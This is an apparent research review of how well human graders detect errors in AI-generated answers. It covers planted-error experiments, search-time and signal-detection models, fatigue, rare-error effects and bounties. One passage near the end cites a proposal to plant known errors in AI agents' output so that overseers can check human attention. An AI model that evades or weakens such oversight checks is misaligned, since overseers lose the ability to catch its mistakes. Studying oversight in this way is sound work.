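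The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether AI now does better than experts on papers like these. GPT-5.5's 71% isn't directly comparable with the 30% at the *BMJ*, because the papers, errors and instructions were all different. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Very few human reviewers write that many, and more comments give a reviewer more chances to find a planted error. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were justified. A fair comparison would give experts the same ten papers and check every comment from both the experts and the AI.

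### How well planted errors represent real ones

A planted error has to be definite enough to score, which can also make it easier to find. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, so he had to make them subtler, partly by deleting text. An AI can also leave traces when it inserts errors. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to write 1,164 contradictions into papers from AI conferences. People who rated 50 of these judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

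Teo and colleagues then tested their AI reviewer on real errors, using papers that the authors had withdrawn after a mistake was found. The reviewer had caught over 70% of the planted contradictions that undermined a paper's main claims, but on the withdrawn papers it raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal only 26% of the time. Some of this gap is probably due to subject matter, since most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and the reviewer was designed for machine learning papers. Some of the withdrawal notices were also too vague to score against.

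Real errors are also hard to find. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. A discrepancy meant two statements or results that couldn't both be true. In one table, for example, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the paper gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

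The study contained 39 known discrepancies. The average reader found fewer than two, missing 95.3% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Half of the readers were medical students, but experience didn't help much. The number of papers a reader had published correlated only weakly (0.13) with the number of discrepancies they found. Even readers who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes found 11.5%.

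Reviewers who don't know they are taking a detection test may be paying attention to other things, such as whether the research is new or important, but this probably explains less of the low scores than one might expect. Four of the five groups in Godlee's experiment knew they were in a study, and so did everyone in Schroter's. Cole's readers were explicitly told to look for discrepancies, but when asked afterwards what they had done, only 30% described doing so in both of the paper's first two tables. Many had gone back to reading the paper in the usual way, comparing the treatment groups and thinking about the conclusions.

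Results can also be distorted if reviewers find out where a test manuscript came from. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers searched the literature and discovered that their manuscript came from a published paper. A few of them assumed it must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder for errors.

A reviewer who doesn't mention an error may still have noticed it. The reviewer may have thought it unimportant, or may have stopped writing once they had enough to reject the paper. Stopping early can't be the main explanation for the omissions, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they listed fewer errors in both Baxt's and Schroter's experiments. In Baxt's, reviewers who wanted to accept the paper listed about 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who wanted to reject it. Some of the more lenient reviewers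 may have seen problems and decided they didn't matter.

Reviewers' opinion of a paper can affect how many errors they report. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers of the positive version reported fewer errors and gave the methods higher scores. Reviewers were assigned at random, so it's unlikely that one group knew more about research methods than the other. Those who received the positive version either looked less hard or were more willing to let problems pass, and we can't tell which from the number of errors they reported.

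## How detection changes with minutes per item

A grader who reports few errors may have stopped looking too soon. Extra time helps graders find errors they could recognise but haven't come to yet, but it helps much less with errors they wouldn't recognise even after an hour of looking.

### A model of search time

A simple model puts numbers on this difference. It is only an illustration, not a fit to data on grading, and it uses the random-search formula, which US Navy analysts worked out in the Second World War for hunting submarines:

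P(t) = P∞(1 − e^(−t/τ))

P(t) is the share of errors a grader has found after t minutes. P∞ is the share this grader could ever find, and τ determines how quickly they find them. The formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to find each remaining findable error in any given minute. If τ is 10 minutes, that chance is about 10% a minute, so the grader has yet to find 37% of the findable errors after 10 minutes and 14% after 20.

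| Minutes per item | Original grader (P∞ = 0.6, τ = 10) | Faster grader (P∞ = 0.6, τ = 5) | More knowledgeable grader (P∞ = 0.9, τ = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24% | 38% | 35% |
| 10 | 38% | 52% | 57% |
| 20 | 52% | 59% | 78% |
| 40 | 59% | 60% | 88% |
| No limit | 60% | 60% | 90% |

More time brings a grader closer to the most errors they can catch, and more knowledge raises that maximum. Going from 10 minutes to 20 gains the original grader 14 points, but the next 20 minutes add only 7, and unlimited time after that adds 1. The more knowledgeable grader finds as much in 10 minutes as the original grader finds in 30.

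In the model, adding a second grader helps more than a longer review mainly when the two graders know different things. Two graders who can recognise exactly the same errors and work for 20 minutes each find 59% of the errors between them, the same as one of them working for 40 minutes. If one grader's ability to recognise an error is independent of the other's, they find 77%.

Real errors vary in difficulty, so graders probably find the easy ones sooner than the model predicts and the hard ones later. More time can also slightly raise the maximum share of errors a grader can catch, if the grader uses it to look things up. The model also leaves out false alarms, which a longer search might increase. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, a paper on judgment and decision-making, cautions more generally that slowing down helps only if it makes sound thinking more likely.

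### Why graders stop early

Graders often stop while more time would still help. One reason may be that each extra minute on an answer is less likely to reveal an error. In the model, if 10% of answers contain an error, the original grader has about a 1 in 175 chance of finding one in the first minute spent on an answer, but only about a 1 in 1,200 chance in the 21st. A grader with many answers left to check has good reason to move on long before then.

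An organisation may want graders to spread their time over more answers. A grader who spends 40 minutes on eight answers will find about three times as many errors as one who spends 40 minutes on a single answer, if all eight are equally likely to be wrong. But the grader will still miss about three-quarters of the errors in those eight answers, which is a bad result if people are going to rely on every answer that passes.

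A grader who finds no error also can't be sure the answer is correct. If an answer starts with a 10% chance of being wrong, that chance falls to about 5% after the original grader checks it for 20 minutes and finds nothing. With unlimited time it would fall only to 4.3%, because this grader would still miss 40% of the errors. To get it much lower, the organisation needs a grader who knows more.

People also tend to miss a second error after finding the first, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays and found that radiologists then missed more of the other abnormalities. Stopping early explains only part of this, since radiologists often keep looking after their first find and still overlook the second. They may be looking for more of the same kind of abnormality.

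A second error doesn't matter much if the grader is only passing or failing the answer, because one serious error is enough to fail it. It matters more if somebody fixes the reported error and then treats the answer as correct. For example, the AI-written proof about Kamnitzer's conjecture still contained an invalidating error after GPT-6 Pro repaired the first one.

### Puzzles with and without a time limit

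Some people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with seven short puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

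Participants typed in their own answers, and those with access to GPT-4o could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, always with a short explanation. The task is closer to taking advice than to grading, and participants could always solve the puzzle themselves. But someone who asks the AI before thinking about the puzzle is in a similar position to a grader reading a finished answer.

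The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked without the AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 got 71.0% right when the AI was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. These averages include the many puzzles on which participants never opened the chat.

When participants consulted the AI, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. If we count rejecting an answer as flagging it, the hit rate was 20% and the false-alarm rate 7%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 1.1. They were poor at telling wrong answers from right ones and leaned strongly towards accepting both.

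For the second experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 485 people, most of them online and the rest in the laboratory. They gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle, with a visible countdown, and gave the other 257 no time limit. Everyone had access to the AI except on one randomly placed puzzle. The table separates the 315 people who consulted the AI at least twice from the 170 who consulted it once or never.

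| Share of puzzles answered correctly | 30-second limit | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, on the puzzle without the AI | 32.6% | 46.9% |
| Rare users of the AI | 34.0% | 51.5% |
| Frequent users, AI set to be right | 71.3% | 80.0% |
| Frequent users, AI set to be wrong | 12.1% | 20.4% |

Removing the time limit helped everyone, but when the AI was wrong, frequent users still missed 79.6% of the puzzles, down from 87.9%.

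Rare users gained more than twice as many points from the extra time as frequent users did. This doesn't establish that time is wasted on people who lean on an AI, because the odds of a right answer roughly doubled in both groups and frequent users started from a much lower level. Participants also sorted themselves into the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The time limit's effect on accuracy also overstates its effect on checking, because a puzzle counted as wrong if time ran out. A better measure of checking is how often people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers. They did so 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, so unlimited time did not make them noticeably more likely to reject a wrong answer.

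One likely reason is that many participants wouldn't have used the extra time. Having more than 30 seconds doesn't help someone who copies the AI's answer after 15. Extra time also had limited room to help, since even people with no AI and no time limit solved fewer than half of the puzzles. But some participants could evidently have done better, because a combination of payment and feedback made people reject wrong answers more often in the third experiment.

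### Half an hour without the right training

Thirty seconds is very short, so the experiment doesn't show whether much longer reviews would make up for missing knowledge. Some older evidence comes from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They gave the questions to skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. These people got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65%.

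In the model's terms, the outsiders were probably already near a low ceiling, and another half-hour would have helped them little. They may not have known which search results to trust or which principle they needed to answer the question.

These people were answering questions, though, not grading answers, so their scores aren't detection rates. The question writers also wanted questions that specialists could answer and outsiders couldn't look up, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary questions.

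### Five minutes per question

Short reviews can leave errors in the material used to grade AI. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 hard academic questions, each with an official answer and a written rationale. If an official answer is wrong, everyone who uses the benchmark will mark correct answers as mistakes.

The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had graduate degrees in their fields, but the estimated review time was only three to five minutes per question. They were not expected to verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes, although they could choose to take longer.

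The makers had a practical reason to keep reviews short. About 13,000 questions had passed an automatic difficulty test, and spending an hour on each would have taken one reviewer more than six years of full-time work.

That difficulty test probably made the reviewers' job harder. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models, and a question could go forward only if the models mostly failed it. A question with a wrong official answer passes this test easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. The makers logged over 70,000 attempts. If, as a hypothetical, 5% of those had a wrong official answer, and no model gave the same wrong answer, about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers would have had wrong answers, or 27%. The test can therefore turn a modest error rate among submissions into a high one among the questions reviewers see.

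In 2025, the AI research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

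The benchmark's makers disputed the size of the problem. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper, reports an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4% with the official answers across the whole public set. The estimate came from students at leading American universities, who solved a sample of the questions in full. A separate review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health found a rate of about 18%.

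They attribute much of the difference to method. In their review, several experts looked at each question and its author could respond. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as flawed, the 18% would have become 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They also describe cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer others had doubted. Some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that proved the answer.

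These objections to the 29% are reasonable, and they are also a reason to watch for false alarms in any audit. But even by the makers' own figures, more than one official answer in seven was open to dispute after expert review and some cleanup.

These percentages don't measure the reviewers' miss rate, because nobody has published how many wrong answers the reviewers removed, and their main job was to check that questions followed the guidelines. The later auditors also had different instructions and, at FutureHouse, AI tools, so the difference in time may not fully explain what they found. The evidence shows only that people who tried to solve the questions, or checked them against the literature, found many problems that reviewers had let through after a few minutes.

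A more thorough repair suggests that there were many smaller problems too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) certified 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct and another 1,143 after revising them, leaving 689 in neither group. Two experts worked independently on each repair, and another expert settled the result. The project looked for ambiguous wording and rationales that didn't match the answer, as well as wrong answers, so these numbers aren't comparable with the 15% or the 29%.

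*HLE-Verified* reports a strong association between models' confidence and errors in a question or its official answer. Organisations could use models' confidence to decide how long reviewers spend on each question, giving most questions five minutes and suspicious ones an hour.

### Review speed and chosen time

Software engineers have collected better data on speed. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other. The developers reviewed their own designs and code. They followed the Personal Software Process, which has programmers record the time they spend on each stage of their work and the defects they find, so the records showed how fast they reviewed.

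Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for the developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines of code an hour or slower, which means at least 15 minutes for a 50-line program, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later study of data from similar courses, found that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design.

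These detection rates are higher than those of the medical reviewers, but developers who review their own programs already know what each part is for, whereas a grader reading an AI's program has to work that out first. However, developers may overlook a defect because they still hold the mistaken belief that caused it.

The developers also chose their own pace, so reviewing slowly may look more useful than it is. Careful people may review slowly and find more defects for other reasons, and adjusting for ability might not remove all of this effect. Finding defects can itself slow a review down if the developer stops to record or fix each one.

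Differences between items can also make longer checking look harmful when it helps. Suppose graders spend 5 minutes on easy answers and catch 60% of the errors, but spend 20 minutes on hard answers and catch 30%. Longer checking would appear to halve detection, even if ten more minutes would have helped on every answer. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern among students grading programs. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but accepted more of the wrong ones, because those programs were harder to check.

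An organisation that looks only at its time logs could conclude that slow graders are its best or that they are its worst. Assigning time limits at random avoids both mistakes, as long as someone also records how much of the time graders use. Random assignment is a good reason to take Shaw and Nave's result seriously, although a 30-second limit on a puzzle is very different from a 30-minute limit on a report.

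## Fatigue, long sessions and rare errors

A grader who spends ten minutes on every answer may still catch fewer errors at some times than at others. Three different problems, usually all called fatigue, can cause this. Detection can decline within a single session, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A grader can be tired after a long day, even if the current session is short. And a well-rested grader who rarely sees an error can become less ready to flag one.

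### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of the usual one. Their detection rate dropped after about half an hour, so Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts.

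*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but that urging observers to pay close attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers who report fewer jumps may have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one (lower sensitivity, or d′), or they may want more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion). Two teams published opposite answers in 1963. In the late 1970s, John Swets concluded that the criterion consistently rose, and that d′ fell only in some tasks, by about 20%. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered.

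Some of those losses of sensitivity may be artefacts. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but many vigilance tasks are so easy that false alarms start near zero and can't fall much further. Only hits then fall, which lowers the calculated d′. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added the names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these decoys, people still became stricter over time, but their sensitivity didn't fall. Klein and Feltmate agree with critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence, and don't rule out real losses in some tasks.

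Observers may also stop paying attention for a while. Suppose someone catches 80% of targets and raises false alarms on 5% of other items, then daydreams through a quarter of the session. The rates fall to 60% and 3.75%. The formulas give a d′ of 2.0 instead of 2.5 and a criterion of 0.76 instead of 0.40, although neither has changed while the person is paying attention. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of one large dataset that replaced evidence for a loss of sensitivity with evidence for lapses like these.

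An observer of Mackworth's clock who looks away misses the jump for good, but a false sentence in an AI's answer stays on the page for the grader to reread. Donald Broadbent, who led one of the 1963 teams, concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view.

### Two hundred mammograms in a row

Breast screening in England is a better comparison, because the image stays on the screen and the reader sets the pace. Two experts examine each woman's mammograms. They normally read a batch in the same order, so if both become less accurate over the batch, they will be least accurate on the same women's images. To avoid this, the trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* proposed having one reader work through the batch backwards.

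Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this on more than a million women. Reversing the order didn't increase the number of cancers found. HealthManagement (2016) reports that it also made almost no difference to how many women the readers recalled for further tests (4.14% against 4.17%) or to how often the two readers disagreed (3.43% against 3.48%).

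The remedy may have failed because there was no decline to correct, or because the batches were too short, with a median of 35 women. But many readers worked through several batches without stopping, so *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to follow 360 experts through as many as 200 women in a row. The rate at which they found cancers didn't change significantly, though a decline is still possible. Compounded over 200 women, the estimate amounts to a fall of about 8% in the odds of finding a cancer, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

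The recall rate did fall, from 4.66% of women at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this as a stricter criterion with no change in d′. They count it as an improvement because far fewer healthy women had to come back for tests. A grader whose criterion for flagging errors rose in the same way might start passing them. Something like this may have happened in Norway, where, in records for 610,104 women, false recalls fell by 19% and cancers found fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. But those records leave out the cancers that readers missed, and nobody had checked whether readers saved difficult cases for later.

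These readers were very practised, each screening at least 5,000 women a year, and they could choose when to rest. In one study, airport screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked detected the same share of simulated threats as screeners on their usual 20-minute sessions. Detection declined over time only when bags came through quickly.

Expert graders who control their own pace could therefore probably work for an hour or two without losing much ability, but they might flag less often and read faster. Reading faster is riskier for them than for radiologists, because radiologists can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second that a mammogram is abnormal, while nobody can check a proof at a glance. The mammogram readers cut their reading time by a quarter. Under the search-time model described earlier, the same proportional cut to a ten-minute review lowers detection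 from 38% to 32%.

### After a day's work

To test the effect of fatigue, Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 20 radiologists and 20 residents look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, half of which had one, before a day of clinical work and again after it. Their average area under the curve fell from 0.885 in the morning to 0.852 at the end of the day, according to the review *Fatigue in radiology*. This measure is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen fracture case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. It doesn't depend on where readers set their threshold for reporting a fracture.

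Assuming the two evidence curves are normal and equally wide, d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. A reader with no bias toward or against reporting a fracture would have caught about 80% of fractures in the morning and 77% in the evening. The drop is small, but it reflects reduced ability, unlike the change in the mammogram readers. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* adds that readers took longer to look directly at a fracture late in the day, whether or not they then reported it.

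Experience seems to have given some protection, since *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that detection fell more among the residents than among the qualified radiologists. The same review mentions conflicting studies from the 1970s and 1980s, some of which found no difference between early and late reading. A later experiment by Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell, *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, again found lower accuracy after a day's work, this time on lung scans. The readers searched for just as long as before, so nobody could have detected the drop in accuracy from their time logs.

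Longer shifts may be worse. *Errors in Radiology* describes a study of residents on 12-hour overnight shifts who made 29% of their major errors in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly. But by then the residents had also gone a night without sleep, and they may have read more cases or harder ones in those hours.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching simulated baggage missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same low-prevalence effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

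*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Their sensitivity didn't reliably change, and professionals' criterion shifted about as much as novices'. The true average shift may be somewhat lower, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

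Becoming stricter is partly sensible. For a grader who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

where p is the share of answers that are wrong. When wrong answers are rare, most faint signs of error come from right answers, so it takes stronger evidence to justify a flag. The table applies the formula to a capable grader (d′ = 2.5) who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

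| Share of answers wrong | Best criterion | Errors missed | Errors passed per 1,000 answers | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 53 of 500 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 36 of 100 | 4% |
| 1% | 1.84 | 72% | 7 of 10 | 0.7% |

The grader's ability is the same in every row. As the model improves, each remaining error becomes more likely to get through, although fewer errors get through in total. Review also reduces the error rate by less, from 50% to 11% in the first row but only from 1% to 0.7% in the last. Wolfe's participants didn't shift nearly this far, so the table exaggerates how much people shift. On the other hand, it keeps d′ fixed, even though a better model's remaining errors are probably harder to see.

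Misses in grading usually do more harm than false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion in the last row is 0 again, and the grader should catch 89% of the errors. But more than nine in ten of their flags would then be false alarms, which would make it hard to stay that suspicious.

Adding graders doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most graders miss an error, a majority vote misses it too, even when some of them caught it.

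Criterion shifts may not explain every miss. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

The laboratory effect may also be stronger than the effect in grading. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Graders seldom get that feedback, which mostly confirms that there was nothing to find when targets are rare. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even shift the opposite way and widen the rare category to include borderline cases. A grader who sees few serious errors might therefore start flagging trivial ones.

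### Do people who grade text show the same decline?

Researchers have published very little on whether people get worse at catching errors in AI-written text over a long session. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people each compare 60 pairs of AI-written stories, at a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, and tracked each person's speed to look for signs of fatigue. But they were rating the stories, with no planted errors to find, so their speed can't show whether their judgment declined. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, people evaluating chatbot answers reported feeling overloaded, but the study doesn't report what share of errors they caught.

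The most detailed recent record comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labelled 3,565 human-written tweets in Setswana, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Runs of the same label also became more common for two of the three students, which could mean they were labelling without much thought.

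Fatigue isn't the only possible explanation for the fall in agreement. The last batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The first figure is surprisingly high for a task with so many borderline cases, and the students may have been sitting together and conferring, although they were supposed to work independently. If so, the early scores were too high and the decline looks steeper than it was. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but mostly before agreement fell. Lower agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that the labels became less accurate.

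Nobody has measured these effects directly in graders, so the evidence from visual tasks has to substitute for now. The low-prevalence effect is the most likely to apply to grading, because it follows from how people weigh evidence and appears in other tasks, such as matching faces. Mackworth's half-hour limit is the least likely to apply, because it comes from watching for signals that vanish. The effect of a long day is somewhere in between. Grading a report takes more reasoning than spotting a fracture, so a tired grader might lose more than three points.

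### Breaks, practice bursts and planted errors

European rules limit continuous baggage screening to about 20 minutes, and British guidance for cervical screening calls for a pause every 10 to 15 minutes. The mammogram data give little support for limits this tight when people set their own pace. After a break, readers went back to recalling more women, and a night's rest had a larger effect than a 20-minute break. A break may therefore make graders more willing to flag errors without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

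The tendency to miss rare targets is harder to counter. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and giving feedback on them. This remedy also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted known targets throughout the task instead. In one experiment, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. With planted targets, they found 74.4% of the real ones, up from 68.7%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Most of the gain was for the letter planted most often, where detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.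 Eye-tracking showed a possible reason: people looked more at shapes resembling the letter they had been finding. If an organisation plants mostly invented citations, its graders may get better at catching those but not faulty reasoning.

This method also requires many planted errors. Becker and colleagues' first experiment added 50 planted targets to 250 trials that contained 25 real ones, which raised the apparent target rate from 10% to 25%. If 1% of answers were wrong, reaching 25% would take about 32 planted errors for every 100 real answers.

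Airports already do something similar with software that projects images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have caught one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and most performance data are secret. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each image.

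Researchers can also use known items to correct graders' verdicts afterwards. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Giving feedback on known cells, half of them cancerous, reduced misses but raised false alarms. Adjusting probability estimates worked better. Some participants estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no, and Epping and colleagues used the known cells to measure how far too low these estimates were and adjust them. Groups of nine answering yes or no missed about 28% of cancerous cells, while the adjusted group estimates missed about 9%, with false alarms at only 3%, so the participants had evidently noticed more than their yes-or-no answers showed.

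*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents to test whether human overseers are still paying attention. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Shorter reviews are weaker evidence of inattention than missed errors are. The mammogram readers sped up by a quarter with no clear loss of detection, and Krupinski's tired radiologists lost accuracy on lung scans without speeding up.

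## What a payment per error does to a grader's decisions

A bounty, which is a payment for each confirmed error, can lead a grader to flag answers on weaker evidence, look harder for evidence, or both. Either change catches more errors, but only looking harder makes the grader better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Looking harder also takes time, while flagging on weaker evidence takes no extra effort, so a bounty too small to pay for extra checking can still produce many extra flags.

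### When a flag is worth making

Suppose a grader has read an answer and thinks it is wrong with probability q. The grader earns V_H for a hit and V_CR for a correct pass, and loses C_FA for a false alarm and C_M for a miss. On average, a flag is worth q × V_H − (1 − q) × C_FA, and a pass is worth (1 − q) × V_CR − q × C_M. A grader who wants to earn as much as possible should flag when

q/(1 − q) > (V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)

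The grader's estimate q depends on the error base rate p and on what this particular answer looks like. The likelihood ratio measures the second part. It is how many times more often wrong answers produce this much evidence of error than right answers do. Multiplying it by p/(1 − p) gives q/(1 − q), so the grader should flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

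Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, credit this rule to a 1966 book by Green and Swets. Under this rule, the best criterion is c = ln β / d′. The earlier formula for rare errors counted only the costs of mistakes, while β also includes the rewards for correct verdicts.

Suppose a grader with a d′ of 1.5 reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If each correct verdict earns $1 and each incorrect one earns nothing, β is 9, and the grader should flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right. An $8 bounty for each wrong answer caught, on top of the $1, lowers β to 1, so the grader should flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

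| | β | d′ | Wrong answers caught, of 100 | Right answers flagged, of 900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal stakes | 9 | 1.5 | 24 | 12 |
| Bounty, same effort | 1 | 1.5 | 77 | 204 |
| Equal stakes, more effort | 9 | 2.0 | 46 | 16 |
| Bounty and more effort | 1 | 2.0 | 84 | 143 |

With the same effort, the bounty triples the number of errors caught, but the 53 extra catches come with 192 extra false alarms, or 3.6 per catch. The weakest flags are worse than this average, because an answer at the new threshold has only a 10% chance of being wrong. A threshold this low makes sense for an organisation only if catching one more error is worth nine more false alarms.

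The bounty also pays graders much more for flagging more answers than for checking them better. At $9 for each error caught and $1 for each correct answer passed, lowering the threshold for flagging earns a grader about $290 more over the 1,000 answers. Raising d′ from 1.5 to 2 after that earns about another $120, or 12 cents an answer. Few people would check more carefully for 12 cents if it took even one extra minute per answer.

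### The smallest bounty that pays for checking

The search-time model from earlier shows how large the bounty would have to be. In that model, a grader who spends t minutes on an answer finds P∞(1 − e^(−t/τ)) of the errors, where P∞ is the share this grader could ever find and τ sets the pace. Suppose each wrong answer contains one error, the grader earns a bounty B only by pointing to it, and a minute of the grader's time is worth w. The expected profit from checking one answer is

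p × B × P∞(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − wt

The first moments of checking are the most productive. If they don't pay, no amount of checking will. They pay only if

B > wτ/(pP∞)

With w = $1, τ = 10, p = 0.05 and P∞ = 0.6, the bounty has to exceed about $333. If the error rate halves, the minimum doubles to $667. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* applies the same search model to factory inspection to find the speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors.

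Above the minimum, the grader keeps checking until another minute no longer pays, which happens after τ × ln(B/minimum) minutes.

| Bounty | Minutes per answer | Share of errors found | Average payout per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $333 | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| $667 | 7 | 30% | $10 |
| $1,000 | 11 | 40% | $20 |
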